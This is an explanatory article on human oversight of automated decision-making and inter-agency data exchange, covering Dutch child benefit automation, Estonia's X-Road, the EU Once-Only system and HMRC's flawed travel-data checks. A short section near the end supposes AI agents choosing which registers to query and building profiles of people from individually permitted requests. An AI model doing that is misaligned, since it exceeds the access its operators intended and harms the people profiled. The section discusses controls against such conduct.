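# Human oversight of AI in public administration and of automated data exchange between agencies

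## The steps of a government case and the places a person can stand in it

Human oversight of AI in public administration is the work officials do to watch, correct or stop the computer systems that help a government agency handle its cases. An official here is a civil servant or other public employee who acts for an agency. Most cases are routine, such as benefit claims, tax returns, traffic fines and permits. A large agency handles millions a year and has probably used computers to do so since the 1960s or 1970s. Much of the software still applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote, while newer systems estimate risks, summarise files or draft text. Agencies' systems also pass records to one another, and each transfer is a data exchange, whether or not a person approves it. The source agency holds the record, and the receiving agency obtains and uses it.

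The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. The definition covers old rule-based software as well as AI. The EDPS gives most weight to oversight in real time, when an official can still stop an output before it takes effect. But a case goes through several programs before a person or a program decides it, and an official at one step may see very little of what happened at the others.

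### One claim, seven steps

Child benefit in the Netherlands is a good example because both outside researchers and the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays it, have described how it works. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) draws on case studies from 2015 and 2016. The agency describes its software in the *Child benefit* entry of the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms.

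The first step is to obtain data. Parents register a birth with their municipality, which enters it in the population register and gives the child a unique number. The data then go to the Social Insurance Bank under a standing subscription, so no official considers whether to send that particular record. If the facts are not available digitally, as often happens with a birth abroad, an official has to establish them.

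The next step is matching, in which the bank's software combines the child's record with those of the parents. The bank also keeps its own records of who has national insurance. An official settles conflicts by deciding whether two entries concern the same person and which to believe if they differ.

The software then prepares the file. It works out whether the parents need an application form, and if they do, it fills in the form and asks them to verify it. It skips the form for a second or later child. In many other schemes an official would read and summarize documents at this point, but here the claimant is the only person who looks over the file in a standard case. Zouridis and colleagues note that agencies count on citizens to report errors, even though the procedure for correcting records does not always work well.

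Some claims leave the automated process at the fourth step, the selection of claims for checking. The software sets a claim aside if it looks like a fraud risk, involves more than one country or lacks data. Officials could also choose claims by hand or at random, but in this process they mostly get the ones the software could not or should not finish.

Then a computer or a civil servant decides the case. The bank's program is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions taken from the child benefit law. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of cases and civil servants decided the rest. By October 2024 the bank said 90% of decisions were fully automatic, though the two figures may not cover quite the same decisions.

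Carrying out the decision means making payments for years. The amount changes when the child turns 6 and again at 12, and parents do not receive the underlying decision unless they ask for it. The bank also notifies the Benefits Agency, which pays a means-tested supplement called child budget. According to the Algorithm Register's *Calculate Child Budget* entry, that agency's software then checks whether the family already receives another allowance. If so, it calculates the supplement, sends a decision and starts the payment. If not, it only stores the data. The family need not have applied, because the law treats child benefit plus another allowance as an application, according to a government answer to parliament published on the state's site Officiële bekendmakingen. One birth registration can therefore lead to two benefits from two agencies without an official opening either file.

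The last step is review. A parent who disagrees can talk to a member of staff, who can look at the case afresh. A machine can help by keeping a record of each calculation, but it can also make a decision hard to remove. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a decision that the agency had withdrawn, because the software had stored it as a code. They could only attach a note saying that the decision was wrong.

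### Automation comes in degrees

A model from engineering helps to sort these steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a person and a machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In this model, automation changes what people do as well as taking tasks away from them.

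Obtaining data is acquisition, matching and preparing the file are analysis, deciding is choice, and paying is action. Selection is harder to classify. From the claimant's side it is only analysis, because nobody has granted or refused anything yet, but it is also a choice about which claims an official will ever see. Review repeats all four functions on a case that already has an outcome.

How far child benefit is automated therefore depends on the case and the step. Data acquisition is almost wholly automatic for a birth in Utrecht but may be largely manual for one abroad. An agency can also have an official make the decision after machines have done every earlier step. *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Roehl, 2022) distinguishes six types of arrangement, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions. The simpler five-level scale below describes one step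 at a time.

| Level | What an official does | What happens if no official acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official does the work with tools | Establishes the facts and decides; software stores and prints | The case waits | Dutch student grants in the first years of computers |
| The machine prepares and the official decides | Accepts, changes or rejects a proposal | The case waits | Dutch student grants in the early 1980s |
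| The machine decides unless an official objects | Can override the result | The result stands | Profiling of jobseekers in Poland, 2014–2019 |
| The machine decides and officials audit | Examine a sample afterwards | The result stands, right or wrong | Welfare payments with sampled checks |
| No case-level human role | Maintains the system; sees a case only if the person complains | The result stands | Dutch speeding fines from cameras |

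The largest change in the table comes between the second level and the third. An official who is too busy delays the case at the second level but lets the result through at the third. An audit takes place after the decision. As the EDPS points out, a harmful decision may already have done its damage by the time a reviewer finds it, and errors in cases outside the sample may never be found.

An agency's own description of its level can mislead. The Polish employment service sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much support they got, and let its advisers override the result. But advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. For many jobseekers, the system must have operated close to the bottom row of the table. Similarly, at the second level, automation bias, the tendency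 to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, can turn a person's decision into a formality.

### What there is to inspect

The level determines whether an official gets to look. What the official can see depends on the kind of system. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort systems largely by this question, and their five classes reduce to four kinds for most purposes:

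- Fixed rules are instructions that people wrote. An official can in principle trace a result back to the rule and the data that produced it.
- Statistical models derive their rules from past cases. In a simple one, such as the model that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an expert can read how much each factor counts. In a complex one even experts can only test how it behaves.
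- Language models produce text, and usually an outside company has trained them. An official can compare the text with the documents in the file, but a model's explanation of its own answer need not reflect how it arrived at that answer.
- Agents are mostly language models that can use other software and take a series of actions. An official needs a view of those actions while they are under way, and a means to halt them. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines, so that it can query state databases for a citizen.

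The first item includes the words "in principle" because fixed rules can be hard to trace in practice. Zouridis and colleagues found that the decision rules in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems were virtually untraceable. Programmers had added to the software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. An old system of fixed rules may therefore be harder to examine than a small statistical model. A readable rule can also produce unfair results. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which might exclude women on maternity leave if the data record them as unemployed.

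Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the kind of system matters. For *Automated decision-making and good administration*, Roehl (2023) interviewed 43 people inside or close to Danish government, and most of the risks and opportunities they named seemed to depend on the degree of automation, not the technique. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that researchers go wrong when they treat "AI" as one thing. The Danish evidence is weaker on this point than it looks, because Roehl first submitted the article in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and the interviewees could hardly have compared a decision tree with a present-day language model or agent from experience.

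### Where discretion goes

Discretion is an official's legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of a case. The best-known account of how computers affect it is Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which follows two Dutch agencies over several decades.

Student grants were once a matter of personal judgement. Officials knew many of the students, rang them up to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also gave some women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could do without a grant. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the step before it, which left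 officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer made the decision, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. In the system that followed, a camera records the number plate and a computer sends a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

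Bovens and Zouridis describe three stages of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases face to face. In a screen-level one, they work through a computer that structures or makes the decision, and in a system-level one, they no longer handle individual cases unless someone complains. Over these stages, discretion moves to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn the law into software, because they have to decide what vague terms mean and which databases to connect. The student grant system, for instance, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, all the affected cases are decided wrongly and in the same direction, whereas a front-line official with the same misreading gets only some of them wrong.

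The change also brought gains. An automated decision does not depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person and a machine share the decision, may be the worst of the three.

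Their argument has limits, some of which they set themselves. It concerns large agencies that apply laws with an if/then structure, and it fits much less well where the law requires officials to weigh interests. Later work also suggests that the transfer is incomplete. Zouridis and colleagues report a study by Jorna and Wagenaar which found that front-line staff in such agencies kept some freedom of interpretation, though it was less visible. In complicated areas of law, officials can still influence a result through how they enter the facts. Ministers and senior managers must also formally approve what the designers propose, although nobody seems to have measured how closely they check the proposals.

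The Social Insurance Bank maintains in its register entry that the outcome is the same whether a human or an algorithm assesses the claim, since both follow the law. This is reasonable for facts such as a child's age or the number of children in a family, but less so when the law leaves room for judgement, or when the record is wrong and only a conversation would reveal it.

### Exchanging a record and deciding on it

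Dutch law separates the transfer of data between agencies from the decisions made with that data, because the two raise different questions. In July 2023 the government ruled on a request from the Social Insurance Bank to change its authorisation for the systematic supply of population data. That ruling, published by RvIG (2023), the Dutch agency for identity data, rests on the law governing the population register and covers the flow of data as a whole rather than each transfer. The child benefit law gives the Social Insurance Bank the power to grant, revise or reclaim child benefit, according to an explanatory text for a bill on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site.

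Before exchanging records, agencies need to know whether the receiving agency may have this type of record, whether the record is accurate enough for the purpose, and whether its terms mean the same under both agencies' laws. People can answer most of these questions once, in advance, for everyone in the register. A decision on a claim, however, depends on whether a particular family qualifies and whether anything about its situation calls for a different outcome. The absence of an official from each transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone considered the family's case.

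Still, the boundary is less firm than the legal texts suggest. Zouridis and colleagues found that receiving agencies mostly took in data without checking the substance, and reused data whose meaning only approximately matched what they needed. Some of those data were themselves the results of decisions. The Dutch tax authority decides about 90% of 11 million annual returns by computer. Each decision also sets a person's official income, which goes into a national database and which other agencies then treat as a fact. If the figure is wrong, a family may receive too little child budget even though the Benefits Agency applied its own rules correctly. An official there who checked only the calculation would find no error.

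## How agencies exchange data without a person approving each transfer

A source agency can send changes as they happen, as the Dutch population register does for the Social Insurance Bank, or a receiving agency can request a record when it needs one. Estonia's X-Road, which agencies have used since 2001, works in the second way. It consists of shared rules and software and has no central database. Each agency keeps its own register, and messages go directly from one agency to the other.

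### One request on X-Road

Suppose a benefits agency wants a claimant's address from the population register. A good deal has to happen before it can ask. According to X-Road's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2015), both agencies must have joined X-Road, signed a contract for the use of this service and connected their systems to it. The source agency must also have opened the service to this particular agency, since X-Road gives other members no automatic access to a service that one of them publishes. After that, a request runs as follows:

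1. The benefits agency's software writes a request that names the service and the user on whose behalf it is asking. It hands the request to the agency's security server, a gateway computer that handles all X-Road messages.
2. The security server checks that it knows the software, signs the request with the agency's key, stores a copy in its log and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
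3. The population register's security server checks that this agency may use this service and that the signature is valid. It logs the request and passes it to the register.
4. The register returns the address. Its security server adds a hash of the request (a short code calculated from the request's exact content), then signs, logs and sends the reply.
5. The benefits agency's security server checks the signature and compares the hash with the request it sent. It logs the reply and delivers the address.

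If a check fails, the software gets an error message instead of an address. The exchange also stops if the server can't write the log. An outside authority time-stamps the logs slightly later, in batches, so that no message has to wait. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which develops X-Road, says in *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* that a server stops processing messages once stamping has failed for four hours, unless its administrator has set a different limit.

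All this is good evidence that one agency asked a question and another gave a certain answer, but weaker evidence of who wanted to know and why. Under the design in *X-Road Architecture* (2015), the source controls access by organisation, and the benefits agency has to check which of its own staff may ask. Agencies keep their own logs of what staff do but, according to NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained*, do not usually sign or time-stamp them. An agency can also reduce what its security server records. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes settings for full logs, message headers only and no logs, and only full logs can serve as evidence.

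### What a citizen can see

Estonians can look up some of these requests in the Data Tracker, a page on the state portal that lists who viewed their data, when and for what purpose. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page, each register's owner has to build its own connection. Joining has so far been voluntary, and only 22 of more than 300 registers have joined, according to Tähismaa (2026), *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would make the tracker compulsory by the end of 2030, and sent it to parliament. Entries would stay visible for three years. People under investigation would see the relevant entries only after the restriction ended.

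The bill would require the agency that requests data to report the request to the tracker, because that agency knows best which public task it was carrying out. The Estonian Health Insurance Fund (Tervisekassa) objected in *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026) that it currently does the reverse, with the register that supplies the data reporting the request. The new rule should produce better explanations, but it also means that an agency reports on itself. An auditor could still compare the agency's reports with the message log at the source, if the source keeps one.

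Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate sees the tracker mainly as a deterrent. In the Plantera interview *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Kirss gives the example of a doctor who opens a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity. The penalty is typically no more than €100, and Kirss thinks the knowledge that someone may notice matters more. This is an official's judgement, unsupported by figures. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, has said that the tracker helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). A routine query that returned the wrong figure is much harder for a citizen to spot than the name of a doctor they have never visited.

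### When the person requests the transfer

The EU's Once-Only Technical System carries documents between authorities in different member states, so that people do not have to collect certificates abroad. The person concerned starts the transfer. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1724 sets out the rules, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1463* (2022) adds the technical detail.

A student applying to a university in another country, for example, may need proof of a diploma. The university's website explains the system, and the student selects the type of evidence and logs in with an electronic identity. The student must then make an explicit request that is freely given, specific and informed. The system finds the authority that holds the diploma and lets the student preview the document and decide whether to go ahead. If the student agrees, the university receives the document,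 which it may use only for this application and must treat as authentic.

No official at either end needs to approve the transfer. A student who notices a misspelt name or a missing grade in the preview can stop the transfer but cannot correct the document. "Authentic" here means only that the university can rely on the document being the one the foreign authority issued. That authority may still have recorded the wrong grade.

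The system covers only listed procedures, and only evidence that authorities already issue in a suitable electronic form. EU or national law can allow an exchange without an explicit request or without a preview. EU-level procedures that have their own exchange mechanism mostly fall outside these rules. The student may always send the diploma some other way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires authorities to tell people how their data is used, even when there is no preview.

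The system went live in December 2023, but its use is still limited. The Portuguese government's *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026) reports 255 procedures, 377 types of evidence and 95 connected authorities at the start of 2026. The EU aimed to connect every competent authority within the year.

### Where officials do act

Nobody approves each address lookup on X-Road, but people decide almost everything about it beforehand. Legislators and lawyers decide whether the benefits agency may have addresses, and for what purpose. Specialists from both agencies define the fields in the reply, and an administrator at the source grants access. Afterwards, auditors read the logs, and staff deal with errors and with claimants for whom the register returns no match.

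Having an official approve each message would add little. Every request would show the same agency asking for the same field for the same purpose. To judge whether a particular claimant's address was necessary, the official would have to read the claim, which the source agency does not have and usually has no right to see. With thousands of requests a day, the official would soon approve them out of habit. Misuse tends to show up as a pattern, such as one employee looking up hundreds of people in an evening, which an auditor can see far better in a log than an approver can in a single message. Approval by a person makes more sense for a request whose content or purpose is not fixed, such as one for a copy of a whole register or a file of free text.

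The decisions made in advance therefore matter more, and people do not always make them properly. Estonian agencies can query bank accounts through the country's enforcement register. In the summer of 2025 Pakosta suspended the Financial Intelligence Unit's access after an inspection found that the unit had obtained bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent. The Chancellor of Justice, who checks that laws and agencies respect the constitution, had said that parliament should decide who may see such data. Parliament did so in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026).

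The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, illustrated a drawback of the suspension with the example of money stolen in Finland and moved to an Estonian account. The unit could not have told Finland where the money went or whether it was still there, he said in Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026).

Account holders could not have noticed any of this. According to a document of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, the enforcement register only passes queries on and does not store their content. The government therefore made connection to the Data Tracker a condition of access. In October 2026 the ministry ordered access cut off for the police and the Internal Security Service because they had missed the deadline. According to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026), the service's head, Margo Palloson, replied that the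 law did not require the Data Tracker for its security work.

More ordinary registers have problems too. Estonian agencies are supposed to have their registers' documentation approved and to record any change in the data they hold. They often seek this approval late or never, and frequently leave changes unregistered, according to the memorandum explaining the November bill, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026). An agency receiving the data may then rely on a description of a field that no longer matches its content.

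### What a valid message can get wrong

X-Road's signatures show that a figure arrived exactly as the source sent it. X-Road does not convert data, so the receiving agency has to know what the figure means.

Income is a good example because tax and benefit laws often define it differently. Imagine that Anna earns €4,000 a month from January to June 2025 and then loses her job. From July she gets a tax-free training grant of €600 a month. A benefit tops up any month's income to €1,500, and the law on this benefit counts the grant as income. The tax authority correctly records Anna's taxable income for the year as €24,000. The benefit for July to December depends on which figure the benefits agency uses:

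| Figure used | Monthly income, July–December | Benefit for the six months |
|---|---|---|
| Annual taxable income divided by 12 | €2,000 | €0 |
| Taxable income in each month | €0 | €9,000 |
| Income in each month as the benefit law defines it | €600 | €5,400 |

With the first figure, Anna gets nothing in the months when she most needs the money. With the second, she gets €3,600 too much, which the agency may later reclaim. In either case, every message could pass every technical check. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on the same kind of averaging. The EU's once-only rules provide for a repository of shared data models, which should help agencies notice such differences. However, a shared definition cannot produce monthly figures from a register that holds only annual ones.

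The data may also be out of date. If Anna claims in November 2025, the tax authority does not yet have an annual figure for 2025, so it may send the one for 2024, when she worked all year. A live query returns the register's current entry, while a copy held by the receiving agency gets older every day. But even the current entry may be out of date, for instance if someone has moved without telling the municipality. Slovakia's government approved a bill in August 2026 under which criminal-justice authorities should avoid passing on incorrect, incomplete or outdated data, according to Teraz.sk's *Vláda schválila návrh o ochrane osobných údajov v trestnej oblasti* (2026). A sender can comply only to the extent that it knows which data are wrong, and it may not know how recent a record has to be for the recipient's purpose.

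Records can also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. *DOGE, DHS, and data matching*, a 2025 article by the Identity Project, a US civil-liberties group, describes how officials compared lists of foreign students with the FBI's crime database and revoked visas. The database often includes an arrest but not its outcome, especially if prosecutors dropped the charges. A police officer who finds such an entry can make further enquiries, but if an agency treats it as proof of a crime, a student who was never convicted can lose a visa.

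An error does more damage once several agencies have copied it. The same article reports that an unspecified number of living people lost their Social Security payments after a comparison with death records, and that many were still trying to prove they were alive weeks later. Other agencies and banks also rely on Social Security's death records, so correcting Social Security's records may leave the false entry in place elsewhere.

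### Telling people about a transfer

The EU Court of Justice considered the reuse of personal data for a new purpose in *Bara* (C-201/14, 2015). The Romanian tax authority had passed the declared incomes of self-employed people to the national health insurance fund, which used them to demand unpaid contributions. The agencies relied on a protocol they had agreed in 2007 and never officially published. Smaranda Bara and other taxpayers complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

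The court held that EU data protection law did not allow one public body to transfer personal data to another for further use without informing the people concerned. Romania cited a law requiring authorities to share the data needed to establish whether someone was insured. The court found that these data did not include income, because people without taxable income could also be insured. Only legislation could restrict the duty to inform, so an unpublished protocol was not enough.

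The judgment requires that people can find out about a transfer, which gives them some chance to object before a demand for payment arrives. It does not require their consent or an official's approval of each transfer. The GDPR, which has since replaced the directive that the court applied, keeps the duty to inform people but makes an exception where a law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects their legitimate interests. Agencies can therefore often rely on a published law instead of writing to everyone, though few people are likely to read it.

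### The US order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give officials designated by the president "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", as far as the law allows, and to make it easier to share and consolidate records between agencies. Agency heads had 30 days to report which of their rules hindered this. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created in January, took on much of the work.

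The order also covered data from state programmes with federal funding. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture cited the order when it told states to hand over records of people who receive food benefits. Several states sued, and in October a federal judge in California barred the department from withholding funds from them for refusing.

Other courts have reached different results at different stages. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a case about that access continued. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully when it created a centralised database of Americans' private information, according to WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026). In October 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's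 human resources agency, had broken the law by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE. The court has yet to decide the remedy, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers helped bring the case. Those disclosures began before the March order, so the ruling does not directly test it.

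The argument for pooling data is that an agency cannot notice a duplicate claim, a death or undeclared income if another agency holds the evidence. Making a separate agreement for every comparison takes time, and investigators may not know in advance which records they will need. Mäeker made a version of this argument when complaining about the Finnish money. Pooling also spares honest claimants from proving the same thing repeatedly.

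Opponents of combined databases argue that people gave their data for particular purposes, and that combining it exposes everyone if one insider or attacker gets in. The Identity Project also objects that the required public notices were missing. The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish the routine uses of their records, and a separate law on computer matching adds conditions when agencies compare records to decide on benefits. The group concludes that policy barriers are too easy to remove and that governments should not collect the data at all. That would prevent the abuses, but it would also rule out most benefit systems.

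Detecting fraud is a strong reason to allow specific comparisons, such as checking benefit payments against death records, but a much weaker reason to allow general access. An agency can ask whether a claimant has died without obtaining that person's tax return and employment file. X-Road shows that a country can exchange data on a large scale while leaving each register where it is. It does not settle how to find kinds of fraud that nobody has yet thought to check for. Investigators may have a better claim to wider access for that purpose, at least for a limited time.

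### When an AI agent sends the request

X-Road grants access to organisations, and Article 14 deals with authorities and users. Neither treats an AI agent as a separate kind of requester. If a benefits agency let an AI agent use its connection, the population register would receive what looked like an ordinary request from the benefits agency.

AI agents weaken the argument against approving each message, which assumes that people have fixed the content and purpose in advance. A conventional program requests an address at a set point in a claim. An agent might decide which registers to consult, and build a profile of someone from requests that are each permissible individually. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) argues that controls on data access are therefore not enough. It proposes also limiting what an agent may infer, which tools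 it may use and what actions it may take, with checks at the moment it acts. The book is an academic proposal and binds no agency. Until there are official rules, an agency could apply part of the idea by restricting an agent to a fixed list of queries for each type of case and sending anything else to an official.

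## When a data match leads to action against a person

Agencies often obtain records to compare them with their own. In a data match, software links the entries that two agencies hold about the same person and reports where they agree or conflict. The agency may then take an adverse action, a step that harms the person's position, such as stopping a payment. The agency can make a mistake by linking the records of two different people or by drawing the wrong conclusion from correctly linked records.

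### Linking the records

Exact matching links two records only if certain fields are identical. It works best when both agencies use the same identity number. Without one, the software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and it misses people who have married, moved or had their name misspelt. Even with a shared number, one mistyped digit can attach a stranger's record to a claimant.

Probabilistic matching tolerates some disagreement between two records and estimates how likely they are to belong to one person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised the method in 1969. For each field, the software takes the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and divides it by the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. If the fields are roughly independent, it can multiply the results.

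Suppose, for illustration, that one entry in a file of 50 million belongs to a certain claimant. Birth dates agree in 98% of true pairs, where both records belong to the same person, and in 1 in 20,000 false pairs, so a matching birth date multiplies the odds of a true pair by 19,600. The claimant's full name agrees in 90% of true pairs. If the name is rare and agrees in only 1 in 50,000 false pairs, a matching name multiplies the odds by 45,000, and an entry with the same name and birth date has about a 95% chance of being the right one. If the name is common enough to agree in 1 in 2,000 false pairs, the chance falls to about 41%, though the entry looks just as convincing on a screen.

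An agency usually accepts links that score above one threshold, rejects those that score below another and leaves the rest to an official. Lowering the acceptance threshold finds more of the true pairs but also wrongly links more records that belong to different people.

### From a match to a conclusion

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad are usually no longer entitled to it, but some never report the move, and HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against airline passenger records. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

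The Home Office looked for claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC had to make several assumptions to conclude from a passenger record that a family was no longer entitled. The audit report and *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, by The Detail, the news site that first exposed the problems, contain examples of each assumption failing.

| Assumption | How it failed |
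|---|---|
| The passenger is the claimant | HMRC wrote that Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had moved to Spain; she had no passport and had never been there |
| The passenger travelled | Airlines send details before departure; one woman never took her flight to Norway because the wedding there was off, and another was in intensive care |
| No recorded return means no return | Families flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, or flew out and came back by ferry |
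| The absence ended the entitlement | Government employees posted abroad can keep the benefit, as can some people covered by the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU |
| The absence fell within the claim | Some of the children were born after the trip |

Better matching would help only with the first assumption, because even a perfect identity number would link a mother in intensive care to the flight she missed. The Home Office had told HMRC that travel data could not settle where someone lived and should be only a starting point for enquiries.

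### What share of matches is right

Even an accurate match produces many false alarms if few people in the population have done what the agency is looking for. Let *p* be the share of claimants who are ineligible, *d* the share of those whom the match detects, and *f* the share of eligible claimants whom it wrongly picks out. Then:

share of matches that are right = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

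If, for illustration, 1% of 6.9 million claimants were ineligible, and the match detected 90% of them but also wrongly picked out 1% of eligible claimants, it would pick out 62,100 of the 69,000 ineligible claimants and 68,310 of the 6,831,000 eligible ones. Even with that low error rate for eligible claimants, only about 48% of the matches would be right.

If only 0.1% of claimants were ineligible, about 8% of the matches would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise the share of correct matches from 48% to about 90%. A further check can have a similar effect if it uses a source that fails for different reasons. Payroll records are useful here because they would still show wages for someone who bought a plane ticket but did not fly. A check that cleared half the false alarms and none of the correct matches would raise the share from 48% to about 65%.

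HMRC's pilot produced figures close to those in the illustration. Of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, HMRC eventually judged 2,245 ineligible, or 1.1%. It had also matched 1,938 people who turned out to be eligible or to have a job in the UK, about 1% of the remaining claimants. The detection rate is unknown because nobody investigated the claimants without a match.

### The 2024 pilot

HMRC began discussing the idea with the Home Office in 2021. The Digital Economy Act, which provided the legal basis, requires a pilot first, and the pilot ran from March to December 2024.

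Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance staff checked the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant had kept working in the UK. This took some judgement, because PAYE also shows pensions from former employers, and a company director can draw a salary while living abroad. The check could not help people who were self-employed or had no job, but it removed 12% of the matches, and those families never heard about the investigation.

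HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. Those found ineligible made up 54% of all the matches it investigated, including those that the payroll check had removed. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

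HMRC took the high rate of ineligible claims, 61% of matches, as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 39% of matches were wrong, and in the pilot this left 1,411 eligible families without the benefit while they looked for documents.

### The 2025 rollout

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. When those staff were delayed, it used temporary staff instead and decided that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. They also agreed on a longer form for people who had travelled to most European countries. The form had 73 questions, and nobody tested it on claimants.

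In a third change, made by accident, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The proportion of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing had looked unusual.

HMRC started in August with a few hundred enquiries a week and increased the number sharply from mid-September. In total it opened 23,794 enquiries, and it suspended payments immediately in every case. By mid-October so many claimants were phoning that managers knew something was wrong. Yet HMRC opened the most new enquiries, 5,240, in the week beginning 20 October. It stopped opening them at the end of the month.

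It then trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC apologised, allowed an extra four weeks for replies and offered compensation for proven loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people.

Complaints and compensation payments are weak measures of the harm, though HMRC cited their low numbers as a sign that it was limited. HMRC tracked complaints only for Child Benefit compliance work as a whole, and people whose money has stopped are more likely to phone than to file a complaint. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout, nearly one per enquiry. It could not tell the auditors how long families had waited for their money on average.

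HMRC also told the National Audit Office that it had not automated the decisions, because staff made each suspension themselves. Staff did make them, but without the payroll evidence, which was the best available reason to disagree with a match. HMRC had already judged that many of these staff could not interpret that evidence. They could therefore do little to protect an eligible family.

### Who was supposed to notice

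An internal audit in December 2025 found that the project had no senior responsible owner, the single person accountable for a government project. No committee had to approve the move from pilot to full operation, and nobody formally assessed the risk of dropping the payroll check. HMRC told the auditors that its staff had felt empowered to decide these matters themselves.

A cross-government board, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, approved the data sharing. The board was responsible for checking whether the exchange was lawful, necessary and secure, and it left the handling of cases to HMRC. HMRC regarded the planned changes as internal matters and did not mention them before the board gave its final approval in July 2025. The board therefore approved a wider rollout based on a pilot that HMRC no longer planned to follow.

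HMRC had considered the effect on eligible claimants beforehand, but expected only a small administrative burden. It argued that checking fewer than 2% of claimants was better than regularly asking all of them to reconfirm their eligibility. This is a good argument for using travel data to decide whom to ask, but it does not justify stopping payments before those people answer.

The Northern Ireland problem should also have been easier to spot. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry (90%) proved eligible. If the pilot's rate was similar, 140 cases were plenty to reveal the problem, provided someone examined them separately.

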